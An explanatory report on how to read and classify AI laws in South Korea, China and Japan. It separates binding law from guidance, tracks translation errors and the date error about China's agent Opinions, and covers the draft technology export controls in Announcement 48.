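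English translations of the title of Korea's AI Basic Act differ. CSET calls the law a "framework act" because Korean translation guidelines recommend that term, but notes that "basic act" would be more literal. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* uses "Foundation for Reliability" where CSET uses "Trust". The act number alone doesn't identify the statute either, because it belongs to the law that made a change, and one law can change many statutes. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists Act No. 21065 of October 2025 among the laws that produced the current AI Basic Act. The institute's list of recent translations shows the same number beside the Statistics Act and the Submarine Mineral Resources Development Act. A search should therefore use both the Korean title and the number.

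### The decree and the compute threshold

On 8 September 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT presented a draft of the presidential decree that contains the compute threshold. It opened the formal consultation on 12 November.

News of South Korea's draft AI decree reached English readers at once, but accurate details took longer. MLex's *South Korea publishes draft of AI law's decree for public comments* (2025) is timestamped 03:00 GMT, or noon in Seoul, when the Ministry of Science and ICT had scheduled its press release. The draft itself was on the ministry's notice board. The English texts in circulation included the ministry's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a version of the press release that names no translator and gives two incorrect dates for the Act's entry into force, 26 January 2022 and 26 January 2026.

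It also gives the threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations "per second". An attachment to the same release leaves out "per second" but loses the superscripts, so the South Korean threshold appears as "1026" and the EU's as "1025".

The words "per second" turn an amount of work into a speed. A data centre with a million chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, performs 10^21 operations per second. That is only a hundred-thousandth of the threshold if the threshold is a speed of 10^26 operations per second. If the threshold is a total of 10^26 operations, the same chips would reach it in 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours, at full speed. The press release calls the figure "cumulative", which suggests that it is a total, because a speed can't be cumulative.

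Specialists made the same mistake. A footnote in the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* defines FLOPs as calculations in one second, and Eichen's detailed legal guide, *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, also uses "per second". Comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

The President signed the decree on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) identifies it as Presidential Decree No. 36053. According to the entry, the final decree dropped the provisions on safety and transparency and kept only start dates, a repeal and transitional arrangements for a committee. The database marks the outcome as "rejected".

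That is almost certainly wrong. If it were true, Article 32 would have no compute threshold and its duties would apply to nobody. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, describes the decree in force as containing detailed tests for foreign companies. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), on a later proposal to amend the decree, provides indirect evidence. One amendment concerns Article 2-2, which defines groups of people who have difficulty using AI. Such a number normally means the article was inserted after an existing Article 2, so the decree must already have had a main body.

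The most likely explanation is that whoever wrote the entry read only the supplementary provisions. In Korean laws, these come after the main text, and they cover exactly the matters that Digital Policy Alert lists. Anyone can settle the question by looking up Decree No. 36053 in the Korean Law Information Center and scrolling up to the main text.

Other English sources were slow to reflect the final decree. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), dated 27 January, still takes the threshold from the consultation notice. That figure hadn't changed, so it was still correct, but a company relying on the November summary would have had the wrong test for another requirement. Large foreign AI companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if they meet any of several tests, most of them based on revenue or users. In the November draft, one test was whether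 the ministry had asked the company for data after an incident. In the final decree, according to the International Trade Administration, that test is whether the company has been fined for ignoring an order to stop or correct something.

### What the largest models' developers must do

Compute is only one of the criteria for the safety duties, and sources differ on whether exactly 10^26 operations meets the compute criterion. The International Trade Administration writes "exceeding", while Eichen writes "equal to or greater than", which matches the ministry's draft. No developer is likely to use exactly that much compute, but a database should copy the decree's wording.

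Eichen describes the duties in the most detail. The developer must have a programme for finding, assessing and reducing risks throughout the model's life. People independent of the development, business and marketing teams must assess the risks, and the developer must update its assessments every quarter. After adding a safeguard, it must reassess the risk to see whether the safeguard worked.

The developer must also watch for safety incidents, and Eichen's examples include "loss of control". It must tell the ministry within 24 hours of learning of an incident, send a first report on its response within seven days, and report on the resolution within fifteen. Separately, it must send the ministry documentation of its safety measures within three months of determining that the model qualifies, and again within a month if a change to the model raises the risk.

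These deadlines are demanding, and an analyst would want to know which document sets them. A presidential decree is law, but Eichen describes both the decree and the ministry's guidelines as "interpretive rather than legally binding", which is true only of the guidelines. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* separates the layers more carefully. It places the decree below the Act, followed by ministry notices that specify matters such as when to file, and then non-binding guidelines. The reporting deadlines may well come from a notice, but an analyst would have to check the Korean documents to confirm this.

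Another detail in Eichen's guide needs checking against the Korean. The guide says that a company that substantially modifies someone else's model can take on the developer's duties, and it gives "retaining" at least a third of the parameters as an example. The intended word may be "retraining", since keeping parameters doesn't modify a model. The correct wording could determine who has to report to the ministry when a company builds on a large open-weight model.

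### Which text took effect

When the Act came into force on 22 January 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials regarded the Act's safety duties for frontier AI as a world first. South Korea may have been the first country to impose such duties by national law, but the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025.

The Act that came into force differed slightly from the version CSET had translated. On 30 December 2025 the Assembly passed an amendment that combined nine more bills, as MLex (2025) reported a few hours later. DLA Piper dates the vote to 31 December. The government promulgated the amendment on 20 January 2026 as Act No. 21311, and part of it took effect two days later, along with the original Act. The rest took effect on 21 July.

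Comparing the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English headings takes a couple of minutes and reveals some of the changes. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025) version, Article 7 sets up a National Artificial Intelligence Committee. In the amended version, it concerns a Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, and new articles cover research institutes. Article 32 is still headed "Obligation to ensure AI safety", but an amendment can rewrite an article without changing its heading, so the text of Article 32 still needs comparing in Korean.

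The institute's own translations come later. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *번역공정*, a description of its translation process, gives the usual wait as about six months from the date a law takes effect, which for the decree would mean around 22 July 2026. But the government approved a revised decree on 14 July to accompany the amendments due on 21 July, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). A translation of the original decree that arrived on schedule could therefore have been a day out of date. The revisions that MLex describes concern public procurement and support for businesses and users, so they probably made little difference to frontier developers.

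The next changes to the Act may matter more. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counted nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits on an AI agent's authority in advance. In early August, seven were with the science committee and two were still open for public comment. Analysts should save the Korean text of each bill now. If the Assembly merges these bills as it merged the first nineteen, the final law may not show which bill a clause came from.

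## Telling binding law from guidance and plans

An analyst who has the official text still has to work out whether it is legally binding. A document is binding if it creates duties that an authority can enforce. To judge this, it helps to ask who issued the document, who it requires to do what, and what happens to those who don't comply.

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding law. The National Assembly passed it, it requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks, and the ministry can order a company to comply and fine it for ignoring the order. A national AI plan mostly sets tasks for officials, and a company can't breach it, even if a very senior body issued the plan.

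Readers often misjudge whether a document is binding because they look only at who issued it. A government's most senior body can publish a text that companies are free to ignore, while violating a few pages of measures from a regulator can get a service shut down.

### China's ranks of documents

| Rank | Issuer | Usual word in the title | AI example | Penalties it can set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
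| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | 法 (law) | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Any |
| State Council regulation | State Council, China's central government | 条例 (regulations) | Network Data Security Management Regulations | Nearly any |
| Departmental measures | Ministries and agencies such as the CAC | 办法 (measures), 规定 (provisions) | Generative AI measures of 2023 | Warnings and limited fines |
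| Opinions and other policy documents | Any government body | 意见 (opinions), 通知 (notice) | "AI+" Opinions of 2025 | None |
| Plans | Usually the State Council or a ministry | 规划, 计划 (plan) | New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 | None |

The last column follows China's Administrative Penalty Law. When no higher law covers a subject, a ministry can set fines up to a limit that the State Council normally puts at 100,000 yuan (about $14,700). The law firm Reed Smith gives the same figure as the maximum fine for failing to meet China's AI and algorithm requirements. The fine is small for a large company, but regulators can also order a shutdown or revoke a business licence. Policy documents and plans cannot set penalties.

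The Legislation Law also bars a ministry's measures from increasing anyone's obligations without a basis in a statute or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. This is one reason Chinese measures usually open with a list of the laws they implement.

English names often obscure the legal rank of Chinese rules. The 2023 rules on generative AI, which English writers usually call a regulation, are departmental measures. Their full title begins with "Interim", which means the authorities expect to revise them, but they bind companies as fully as other measures. The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, are an actual regulation, issued by the State Council. They are mostly about data, but one article requires generative AI providers to manage the security of their training data.

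A document's rank matters more than its issuer's seniority. In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued its Opinions on the "AI+" initiative, a drive to spread AI through the economy. The CAC is far junior to the State Council, yet its measures are binding on companies and the Opinions are not. The 2017 plan also came from the State Council. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*, a law firm's guide, lists it under policies and strategies, as China's first strategic plan specifically for AI.

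A document's title can mislead even a reader of Chinese about its legal status. In March 2025, four agencies issued rules on labelling AI-generated content. The rules are titled "measures" (办法), but the agencies issued them under a notice, which makes them a policy document in form. They impose firm duties but set no penalties of their own, and the authorities are to deal with violations under other laws and measures. Companies therefore have good reason to comply, but an analyst has to consult those other texts to find the penalties.

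A quick way to tell binding Chinese rules from policy documents is to check how the agency published the text. The head of an agency issues departmental measures by signing a numbered order (令), while policy documents usually go out under a notice. Binding rules also use 应当 (literally "should", but "must" in law) for a provider's duties and 不得 ("must not") for prohibitions, while policy documents often use verbs such as "explore", "encourage" and "support".

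Policy documents still matter because officials are expected to carry them out. If the State Council tells ministries to promote AI in hospitals, they will probably do so, and companies will feel the effects through subsidies, pilot projects and later rules.

### A law that adds no duty for developers

The Cybersecurity Law is at the top of the Chinese ranking. The legislature amended it in October 2025, adding Article 20, on AI, with effect from January 2026. The law's rank alone does not establish that China now has binding statutory rules on AI safety.

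According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. It belongs to a chapter on what the government will do to support and promote cybersecurity. Concordia AI concludes that the article creates no new binding obligations for AI developers and mainly signals policy. That reading fits the wording, which assigns every task to the state.

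Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, written by lawyers, agrees that Article 20 sets no detailed compliance obligations, but gives it more weight because it raises AI governance to the level of statute and provides a legislative basis for later rules. Article 20 requires nothing extra of developers for now, but it could make it easier for the CAC to justify new measures on AI risk, since ministries need a legislative basis before they can add obligations.

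Other parts of the same amendment raised the fines for ordinary cybersecurity failures. The amended law covers AI and has tougher penalties, but those penalties don't apply to Article 20. A short news summary that mentions both AI and the tougher penalties could easily lead readers to think that China now fines companies for unsafe AI.

### Steering companies without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in May 2025, requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with the government's AI policies, but it sets no penalty for refusing. The Act also says these businesses should try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries.

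The Act mostly organises the government's own work on AI. It set up an AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national plan for AI. It also directs the government to investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and to give companies guidance and advice based on what it finds. Japanese companies often follow official guidance, even though the country's general law on administrative procedure makes compliance voluntary and forbids officials to punish a refusal. Other laws, such as those on copyright and personal data, still apply to AI and do carry penalties.

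Japan and China therefore leave developers free in different ways. The Japanese Act gives companies a duty but no sanction for breaching it, while China's Cybersecurity Law has serious sanctions but its AI article gives companies no duty. A database that marked both as "binding law: yes" would be correct about their legal rank but would give a safety researcher very little information about what a developer has to do.

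Singapore's framework for AI agents, published by a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations limit access, require human approval for some actions, make particular people accountable, install technical controls, and help users act responsibly. A company that ignores the framework breaks no rule, but it remains responsible under ordinary law for harm that its agent causes.

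The University of Hong Kong note *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts Singapore's "bottom-up" framework for AI agents with China's "top-down" guidelines. The contrast describes their styles fairly, because the Chinese authorities choose the sectors where they want agents used. But it could lead readers to assume that the Chinese document binds companies and the Singaporean one doesn't.

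### What China's agent Opinions contain

The Chinese guidelines on AI agents, whose relevance to AGI was hard to judge from newspaper reports alone, are titled Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and the industry ministry issued them on 8 May 2026.

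Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* has a full English translation of the Opinions, and Sinocism, a newsletter on China, offers a bilingual text. The Opinions have 38 numbered items. Half describe uses the government wants to promote, from factory scheduling to court paperwork, and ten deal with security and governance.

In item 6, the agencies distinguish decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make by itself. They call for clear boundaries between the three but don't draw them or give examples. Users are to keep the right to know what an agent decides on its own and the right to have the final say. Agents are not to exceed what the user has authorised.

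Even the number of categories may not be fixed. Meng, in *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives*, translates the same passage with "such as" before the list. On that reading, the agencies gave three examples of how a decision can be made, and regulators could add more.

Under item 11, the CAC and other regulators are to decide where agents may be used in "sensitive sectors and key industries" and to apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls, in accordance with laws, rules and security standards. The agencies don't name the sectors or set a deadline. For entertainment and office work, they favour self-assessment by companies, reporting, management by platforms and industry self-regulation.

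The Opinions give no effective date and set no penalties. Item 14 comes closest to a penalty by having industry organisations set up voluntary credit evaluations and take "lawful disciplinary actions" over abuses such as false advertising.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) also suggests that the Implementation Opinions are guidance rather than binding law. In it, an official calls them a concrete measure for carrying out the State Council's "AI+" Opinions, whose targets include an adoption rate above 70% for agents and similar applications by 2027. When asked what specific requirements the new Opinions set, the official lists aims, such as better policies and a tiered system of governance, and says the agencies will next improve supporting policies. The Q&A gives no start date, compliance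 deadline or penalty.

An English translation could still make the text seem binding. In the section on basic principles, Geopolitechs writes that efforts "shall adhere" to safety and controllability, while Sinocism has "we will adhere". The Chinese is 坚持安全可控, literally "adhere to safety and controllability", with no word for "shall". Sinocism's version, which Claude translated and the newsletter's staff edited, is closer to the original here. Translators of Chinese policy often use "shall", but English-speaking lawyers read it as a sign of a legal duty.

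News reports described the document in milder terms. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) and Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) both call it guidelines, though Caixin's photo caption says the agencies laid out "rules".

### Did the Opinions become enforceable on 15 July?

An AI-assisted research note states that the agent Opinions "became enforceable on July 15, 2026", and includes a table of three authorisation tiers. If this were right, China would have had the world's first binding national rules on what AI agents may do without human approval. A safety researcher might cite the rules as a model for other countries, or as evidence that China would agree to similar ones in a treaty.

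The note's sources include Reed Smith's client alert on agents in China and an article by a lawyer at another firm. The alert mentions neither the Opinions nor any tiers of authorisation, because it was written before the agencies issued the Opinions. A search index already had a copy of the alert a week earlier, on 1 May.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published Zhao's article *China's new AI rules*. Non-members can read only the opening, which describes July 2026 as a milestone in which China introduced three developments, on AI ethics, AI agents and human-like AI. The opening gives no effective date for the Opinions, but readers could easily think the agent document dated from July, although it came out in May.

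The 15 July date belongs to a different document, the Interim Measures on human-like AI services such as companion chatbots. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, five agencies published those measures on 10 April, to take effect on 15 July. Meng's table of Chinese rules gives the same date for them, as does Li (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Li is a partner at Reed Smith, one of the note's sources, so this later article from the firm could have corrected the mistake.

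In Digital Policy Alert's database, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services* records that the measures entered into force on 15 July. The entry for the agent Opinions, *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development*, lists only their adoption on 8 May. The lack of an entry-into-force date would be weak evidence by itself, since the database was wrong about the Korean decree, but here it agrees with the text of the Opinions.

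The claim in the research note is therefore wrong. The Opinions have no effective date and, as a policy document, could not have created penalties. The three-tier table isn't in the original either. The closest match is a single sentence in item 6.

### How the error spread

A web search to check the note would have found plenty of apparent support. Captain Compliance's *China Tightens the Reins on AI* (2026) covers the same three developments as Zhao. It dates the human-like AI measures to 15 July and then introduces the Opinions with the words "Also effective July 15". This may well be how the measures' date came to be attached to the Opinions, although someone else could have made the mistake first.

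Four more pages repeat the date. Nair's *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework* (2026) calls the Opinions and the human-like AI measures "two binding regulations". Enterprise DNA's *China Just Created the World's First AI Agent Rulebook* (2026) says businesses must already meet filing and testing obligations. Waxell sells software for controlling agents, and its *China AI Agent Rules* (2026) presents that software as a way to meet the supposed requirements. AlgeriaTech describes filing as mandatory but concedes that the authorities have not yet written many of the enforcement rules, including those on penalties.

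These pages agree on the date, but not on what the rules are.

| Text | The three levels | Where filing applies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Opinions | User decides; user authorises; agent decides | "Sensitive sectors and key industries", for regulators to determine |
| Enterprise DNA | Same as the Opinions | Healthcare, transportation, media, public safety |
| Nair | Same as the Opinions | Healthcare, finance, transportation, judicial services, public security |
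| AlgeriaTech | Ranked by the consequences of the action | Healthcare, transportation, media, public safety |
| Waxell | Routine; reversible; high-consequence or irreversible | Finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure, public services |

The list of sectors from Enterprise DNA and AlgeriaTech comes from item 3 of the Opinions, where the agencies support writing mandatory standards for healthcare, transportation, media and public security. Filing, testing and recall are in item 11, which names no sectors. Someone evidently combined the two items into a duty that neither contains.

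Nair's list seems to come from the commentary before Geopolitechs' translation, which gives Geopolitechs' own view of where regulation will be strictest, including finance, healthcare, transport, the courts and public security. Nair also describes "indigenous controllability" as a principle embedded throughout the framework, and "deploy first, govern along the way" as China's guiding philosophy. Both phrases are in Geopolitechs' commentary but not in its translation of the Opinions. Geopolitechs' interpretation may be sound, but Nair repeats it as part of the supposed law.

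Waxell's tiers are further from the original. They depend on how much harm an action could do, while item 6 is about who makes the decision. Waxell classifies deleting duplicate supplier records as a "tier-three action" that needs human approval, but the Opinions don't classify that or any other action. Waxell's tiers also differ from those in the research note, which suggests that they didn't both come from an official table.

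The number of pages that repeat a claim is therefore a poor test of whether it's true. Searching the Opinions for a date and a penalty would have been quicker. An analyst who can't read Chinese can search a translation, then ask a Chinese speaker to check the few sentences that matter.

### Could a document without penalties still bind companies?

Some lawyers treat the Opinions as more than a statement of intentions. Meng calls them a policy document but writes that they give companies clear boundaries and "enforcement bases" for developing and launching agents. Captain Compliance similarly expects regulators and courts to use the voluntary ethics guidelines that China issued in July as a benchmark.

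Many agents already fall under binding rules because they run on generative AI models and handle personal data. Reed Smith warns that a company offering an agent to customers or other outsiders will probably have to file its algorithm and its generative AI service with regulators. A regulator reviewing such a filing could ask how the agent separates decisions that need the user's permission from those that don't, so the company would be unwise to disregard item 6, even though it isn't law.

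But the power to refuse the filing or punish the company would come from the earlier measures, which mainly cover services offered to the public in China. An agent that a company used only internally might not be covered, and the Opinions would not change that. Meng argues that current law leaves large gaps for agents, including who is responsible when an agent places an order or makes a trade by mistake.

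The Opinions still matter because Item 11 tells regulators to work out filing, testing and recall for sensitive sectors, which makes binding rules on those subjects more likely than they were before May. Someone tracking Chinese regulation should record the Opinions as a policy document, leave the effective date blank, and note what each agency has been told to do.

The Opinions only just qualify as relevant to AGI. A developer offering a frontier model as an agent in China would have a reason to build in permission settings and a way for users to overrule the agent, since later rules will probably require both. It would not have to test the model for loss of control or delay its release. That could change if the CAC issues measures under a numbered order, or when China finishes its planned mandatory standard for agents.

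## Reading drafts and promised laws

Much of the news about foreign AI rules concerns rules nobody has adopted yet. Some are complete texts, while others are a line in a government's work programme or a sentence in a speech. An analyst can predict a good deal from a complete official text but very little from a speech.

A draft for comment is a text the responsible body publishes for consultation before adopting it. Its Chinese title normally ends in 征求意见稿. By this stage officials have chosen the subject, the regulatory tools and most of the wording, so the final rule will probably resemble the draft. The adoption date is harder to predict. The CAC finalized its draft on generative AI in three months, but the State Council took almost three years to finalize its Network Data Security Management Regulations, which the CAC had put out for comment in November 2021.

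A scholars' draft is a model law that academics write on their own initiative. The Chinese name is usually 建议稿 ("suggested draft"), which ends in the same character as the name for an official draft. Legislators may borrow from such a text, and its authors may advise them, so it can help readers see which ideas are circulating, but it doesn't show that a law is coming.

If a bill appears in a legislative plan, officials have a mandate to work on it, but there may be no text yet. An analyst can predict that ministries will hold meetings and commission research, but it would be rash to predict the bill's content or date, because governments carry entries over from year to year and sometimes delete them.

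A politician's promise is the weakest of these sources. It shows what the speaker wanted, or wanted people to hear, on a particular day. A promise in an election manifesto is stronger evidence than one in an interview because opponents will quote it later. But a promise has no articles or thresholds, so any forecast about those is a guess.

### Generative AI, April to July 2023

Comparing a draft with the final version is a good way to learn what a regulator will change under pressure. The CAC published its draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It issued the final text with six other agencies in July.

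| Subject | Draft | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China | Art. 2: services to the public in China; research and internal use are exempt | Narrowed |
| Accuracy | Art. 4: output must be true and accurate | Art. 4: take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable | Softened |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Art. 6: all public services | Art. 17: services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people | Softened |
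| Training data | Art. 7: guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Art. 7: take effective measures to improve these qualities | Softened |
| Users' identity | Art. 9: users must give their real identity | No such article | Dropped |
| Prohibited output | Art. 15: stop it recurring within three months, for example by further training | Art. 14: stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities | Deadline dropped, reporting added |
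| Foreign services | No such article | Art. 20: the CAC can have non-compliant services blocked | Added |
| Fines | Art. 20: 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Art. 21: no fines of its own, but regulators can suspend a service | Softened |

The change of scope matters most for AGI because the final measures don't cover what a lab does with a powerful model before release. A Chinese company can train a frontier model, test it and use it internally without coming under the measures, as long as it doesn't offer the model to the public.

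No developer could have met several of the duties before they were softened. Language models sometimes produce false statements, so a company that had to guarantee true output could only have complied by switching its model off. Other changes made less difference than they seem to. The CAC has treated most public chatbots as able to sway public opinion, so they still need an assessment and a filing. Dropping the real-name article didn't make chatbots anonymous, because the Cybersecurity Law already requires many online services to check who their users are.

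The final text kept the April draft's assessment, algorithm filing, duties on training data and provider responsibility for content, but it did not keep the absolute guarantees, the three-month deadline or the fines. When forecasting from a Chinese draft, it therefore makes sense to be fairly confident about what kind of duty is coming and much less confident about how strict it will be.

### Human-like AI, December 2025 to April 2026

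The final measures on human-like AI services are stricter than the draft in some places and looser in others. They would hardly affect how a developer builds a frontier model, but they are a more recent example of how the CAC revises its drafts. The CAC published the draft on 27 December 2025, took comments until 25 January, and issued the final text with four other agencies on 10 April.

The draft covered AI products that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, which could have included almost any chatbot with a friendly manner. The final version covers only sustained emotional interaction, so it generally excludes customer service bots and work assistants. This was a considerable concession to developers of general-purpose models.

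The rules for minors became stricter. The draft allowed minors to use emotional companionship services with a guardian's consent. The final measures prohibit companies from offering them virtual partners or virtual relatives, even with that consent.

If a user talked of suicide, the draft required the company to have a human employee take over the conversation and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The agencies appear to have dropped the compulsory takeover, which would have been expensive for a service with millions of users, but kept a duty to intervene.

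The CAC narrowed the scope of both sets of measures after consultation, but it also made the rules for children stricter, so it doesn't simply weaken a text when companies complain. An analyst who assumed that every final rule would be milder than the draft would have missed the most important change for companion apps.

### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a document that was partly a draft and partly an order. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list. The public had until 15 November to comment, but from the day of publication, anyone exporting a technology on the proposed list had to register the export first.

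The list prohibits the export of some technologies and restricts others, which companies need a licence to export. Of the 40 proposed additions, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six prohibitions and seventeen restrictions among the AI items.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists them in English. The ministries would prohibit the export of AI that writes malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They would also prohibit exports of high-performance agents used in those settings, models trained on China's "core data" (the most sensitive category in its data laws), and certain systems for checking whether audio or video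 is genuine.

The restricted items are broader and include AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, agent technology for planning, tool use and cooperation between agents, the design of certain AI and memory chips, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator chips. The list also includes voice recognition and translation into China's minority languages, as well as models trained on "important data", which are less sensitive than core data. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, that last item does not cover a model if important data make up at most 0.1% of its training data and it meets several other conditions, or if the important data are legally available to the public.

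### The three tests for large models

The item that matters most for AGI covers the core technology of large models, including weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training or use more efficient. A model qualifies if it reaches 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters, or the global top ten.

ChinaTalk points out that the compute figure was already used in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in SB 53, California's law on frontier models. The largest Chinese training runs fall well short of it, so for now only the other two tests have any effect.

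The ranking test is much vaguer. The ministries refer to public evaluations by leading testing organisations and large industry platforms, in China or abroad, but don't name any. A model can qualify on overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or some other measure. ChinaTalk notes that rankings often disagree and that counting usage could bring in weaker models. A cheap model popular with programmers could need a licence, while a stronger but less popular one would not.

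According to Akin, the ranking also counts at the time of export. A company might sign a contract to deliver a model ranked twelfth and find it ranked ninth by the delivery date, perhaps because competitors have withdrawn theirs. With a compute or parameter threshold, the company at least knows before negotiating whether the rule applies.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), an early English report from Bloomberg, gets the tests wrong. It describes the restriction as applying to models trained on "important data" that also have at least two trillion parameters, or that rank in the top ten, and it doesn't mention the compute test. The law firms treat the data item and the size test as separate, and ChinaTalk's account of the large-model item has no data condition. The draft would require a licence to export a three-trillion-parameter model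 trained on ordinary web pages, but on the newspaper's reading a company could export it freely unless the model ranked in the top ten.

### Safety or commercial advantage?

The commerce ministry gave its reasons the same day in answers to reporters, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). A spokesperson said the controls would keep AI under human control at all times and mentioned the risk of 失控 (loss of control) more than once. A safety researcher could quote these lines as evidence that China now restricts frontier models because of fears about AGI.

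They are weak evidence of that. The spokesperson's concrete example is malicious code that might reach terrorists or other hostile groups, which is a worry about misuse. As the law firms describe it, the large-model item controls who may receive the technology and sets no test for dangerous behaviour. A Chinese developer could keep the same model in China, give it more autonomy and use it to build its successor, and the item would not apply.

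Commercial motives explain the item better. ChinaTalk lists it with chip design and computing clusters among the controls that mainly protect intellectual property, and puts cyber capabilities among those that mainly protect state security. It adds that Xi Jinping sees the two aims as connected, since he said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. The proposal is relevant to AGI whatever the ministries' motives.

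### A duty that began at once

Registration is compulsory when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use abroad, when a foreign party becomes its owner or controller, or when the commerce ministry specifically asks. The rule on foreign ownership or control would cover deals like Meta's attempted purchase of the agent company Manus. Exports already under way on 16 October must also be registered. The exporter must name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the price.

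The ministry leaves exporters to determine whether their technology is on the list. They have to use the draft's thresholds to do this, so the thresholds already have a legal effect even though the ministries may still change them. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list in which the ministries introduced registration alongside a draft. It thinks the ministries want better export data before deciding what to license, which fits the ministry's explanation that it wants to understand demand.

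Registering is much easier than getting a licence. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) describes it as a filing before export that needs no approval. The announcement doesn't set a penalty for failing to register, but companies still have good reason to do so because the ministry also runs the licensing system.

This document needs two entries in a tracker, one for the proposed change to the list, on which comments closed on 15 November, and one for the registration duty, which has applied since 16 October and lasts until the revised list takes effect. Labelling the whole document "draft, not in force" would miss the registration duty, and labelling it "AI export controls in force" would wrongly suggest that the licences and prohibitions already apply.

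The technologies and their thresholds are in a separate WPS file, a Chinese word-processing format, so a copy of the web page alone would not show what companies must register.

### What happens to open weights

The ministries propose to leave open-weight models that are already released outside the controls and to let future open releases get automatic licences. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) summarises this in a line under its headline, but the headline itself mentions only restrictions and prohibitions.

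The exclusion for public technology doesn't cover a new model because, as National Law Review points out, a first release is not "already public". The developer of a model that meets one of the three tests would therefore have to use the automatic licence. Once the weights are released, anyone can use them abroad without further permission. Most open-weight developers keep their training code and unreleased checkpoints private, so those would remain controlled.

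It is uncertain how automatic the licence will be. The ministry's phrase is 基本实现"即报即出", roughly "basically achieving export as soon as you file". *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the English account in the state-run Global Times, says exports will be able "to proceed upon registration". It omits "basically", a word that gives officials some room to say no. It also uses "registration" for the future licence, so readers could confuse the licence with the filing that is already compulsory.

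The treatment depends on how a foreign customer accesses the model. The table is based on the ministry's answers and National Law Review's reading of them.

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API (a connection for other software), app or website | No export licence for the access itself |
| In a lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence |
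| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| As weights delivered to a customer | Licence |
| As a new open release | Automatic licence |
| As weights that are already public | No export licence |

The situation in the first row changes if a company moves restricted weights to a server in Singapore to give customers there faster answers. The customers still receive only answers, but the weights have left China. National Law Review warns that the company would have to analyse the move separately. Jincheng Tongda & Neal make the same point about a developer's own cloud, where an export may have taken place even though the developer keeps control of the model.

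None of these concessions apply to prohibited technology. A developer that trained a model on core data could not release it openly under an automatic licence, even if the government strongly supported open source.

### The first releases under the registration rule

Evidence of how the system works in practice came within a week. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a 22 October post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster. According to the post, the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty before releasing models openly and licensing them abroad.

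The post suggests that officials expect open releases to be registered, which the announcement doesn't state. ChinaTalk had noticed a hint of this in a question on the registration form about exports made without a contract. An open release is the obvious example, since nobody signs anything. But the post comes from state media and promotes the policy, so it may have left out companies that had trouble.

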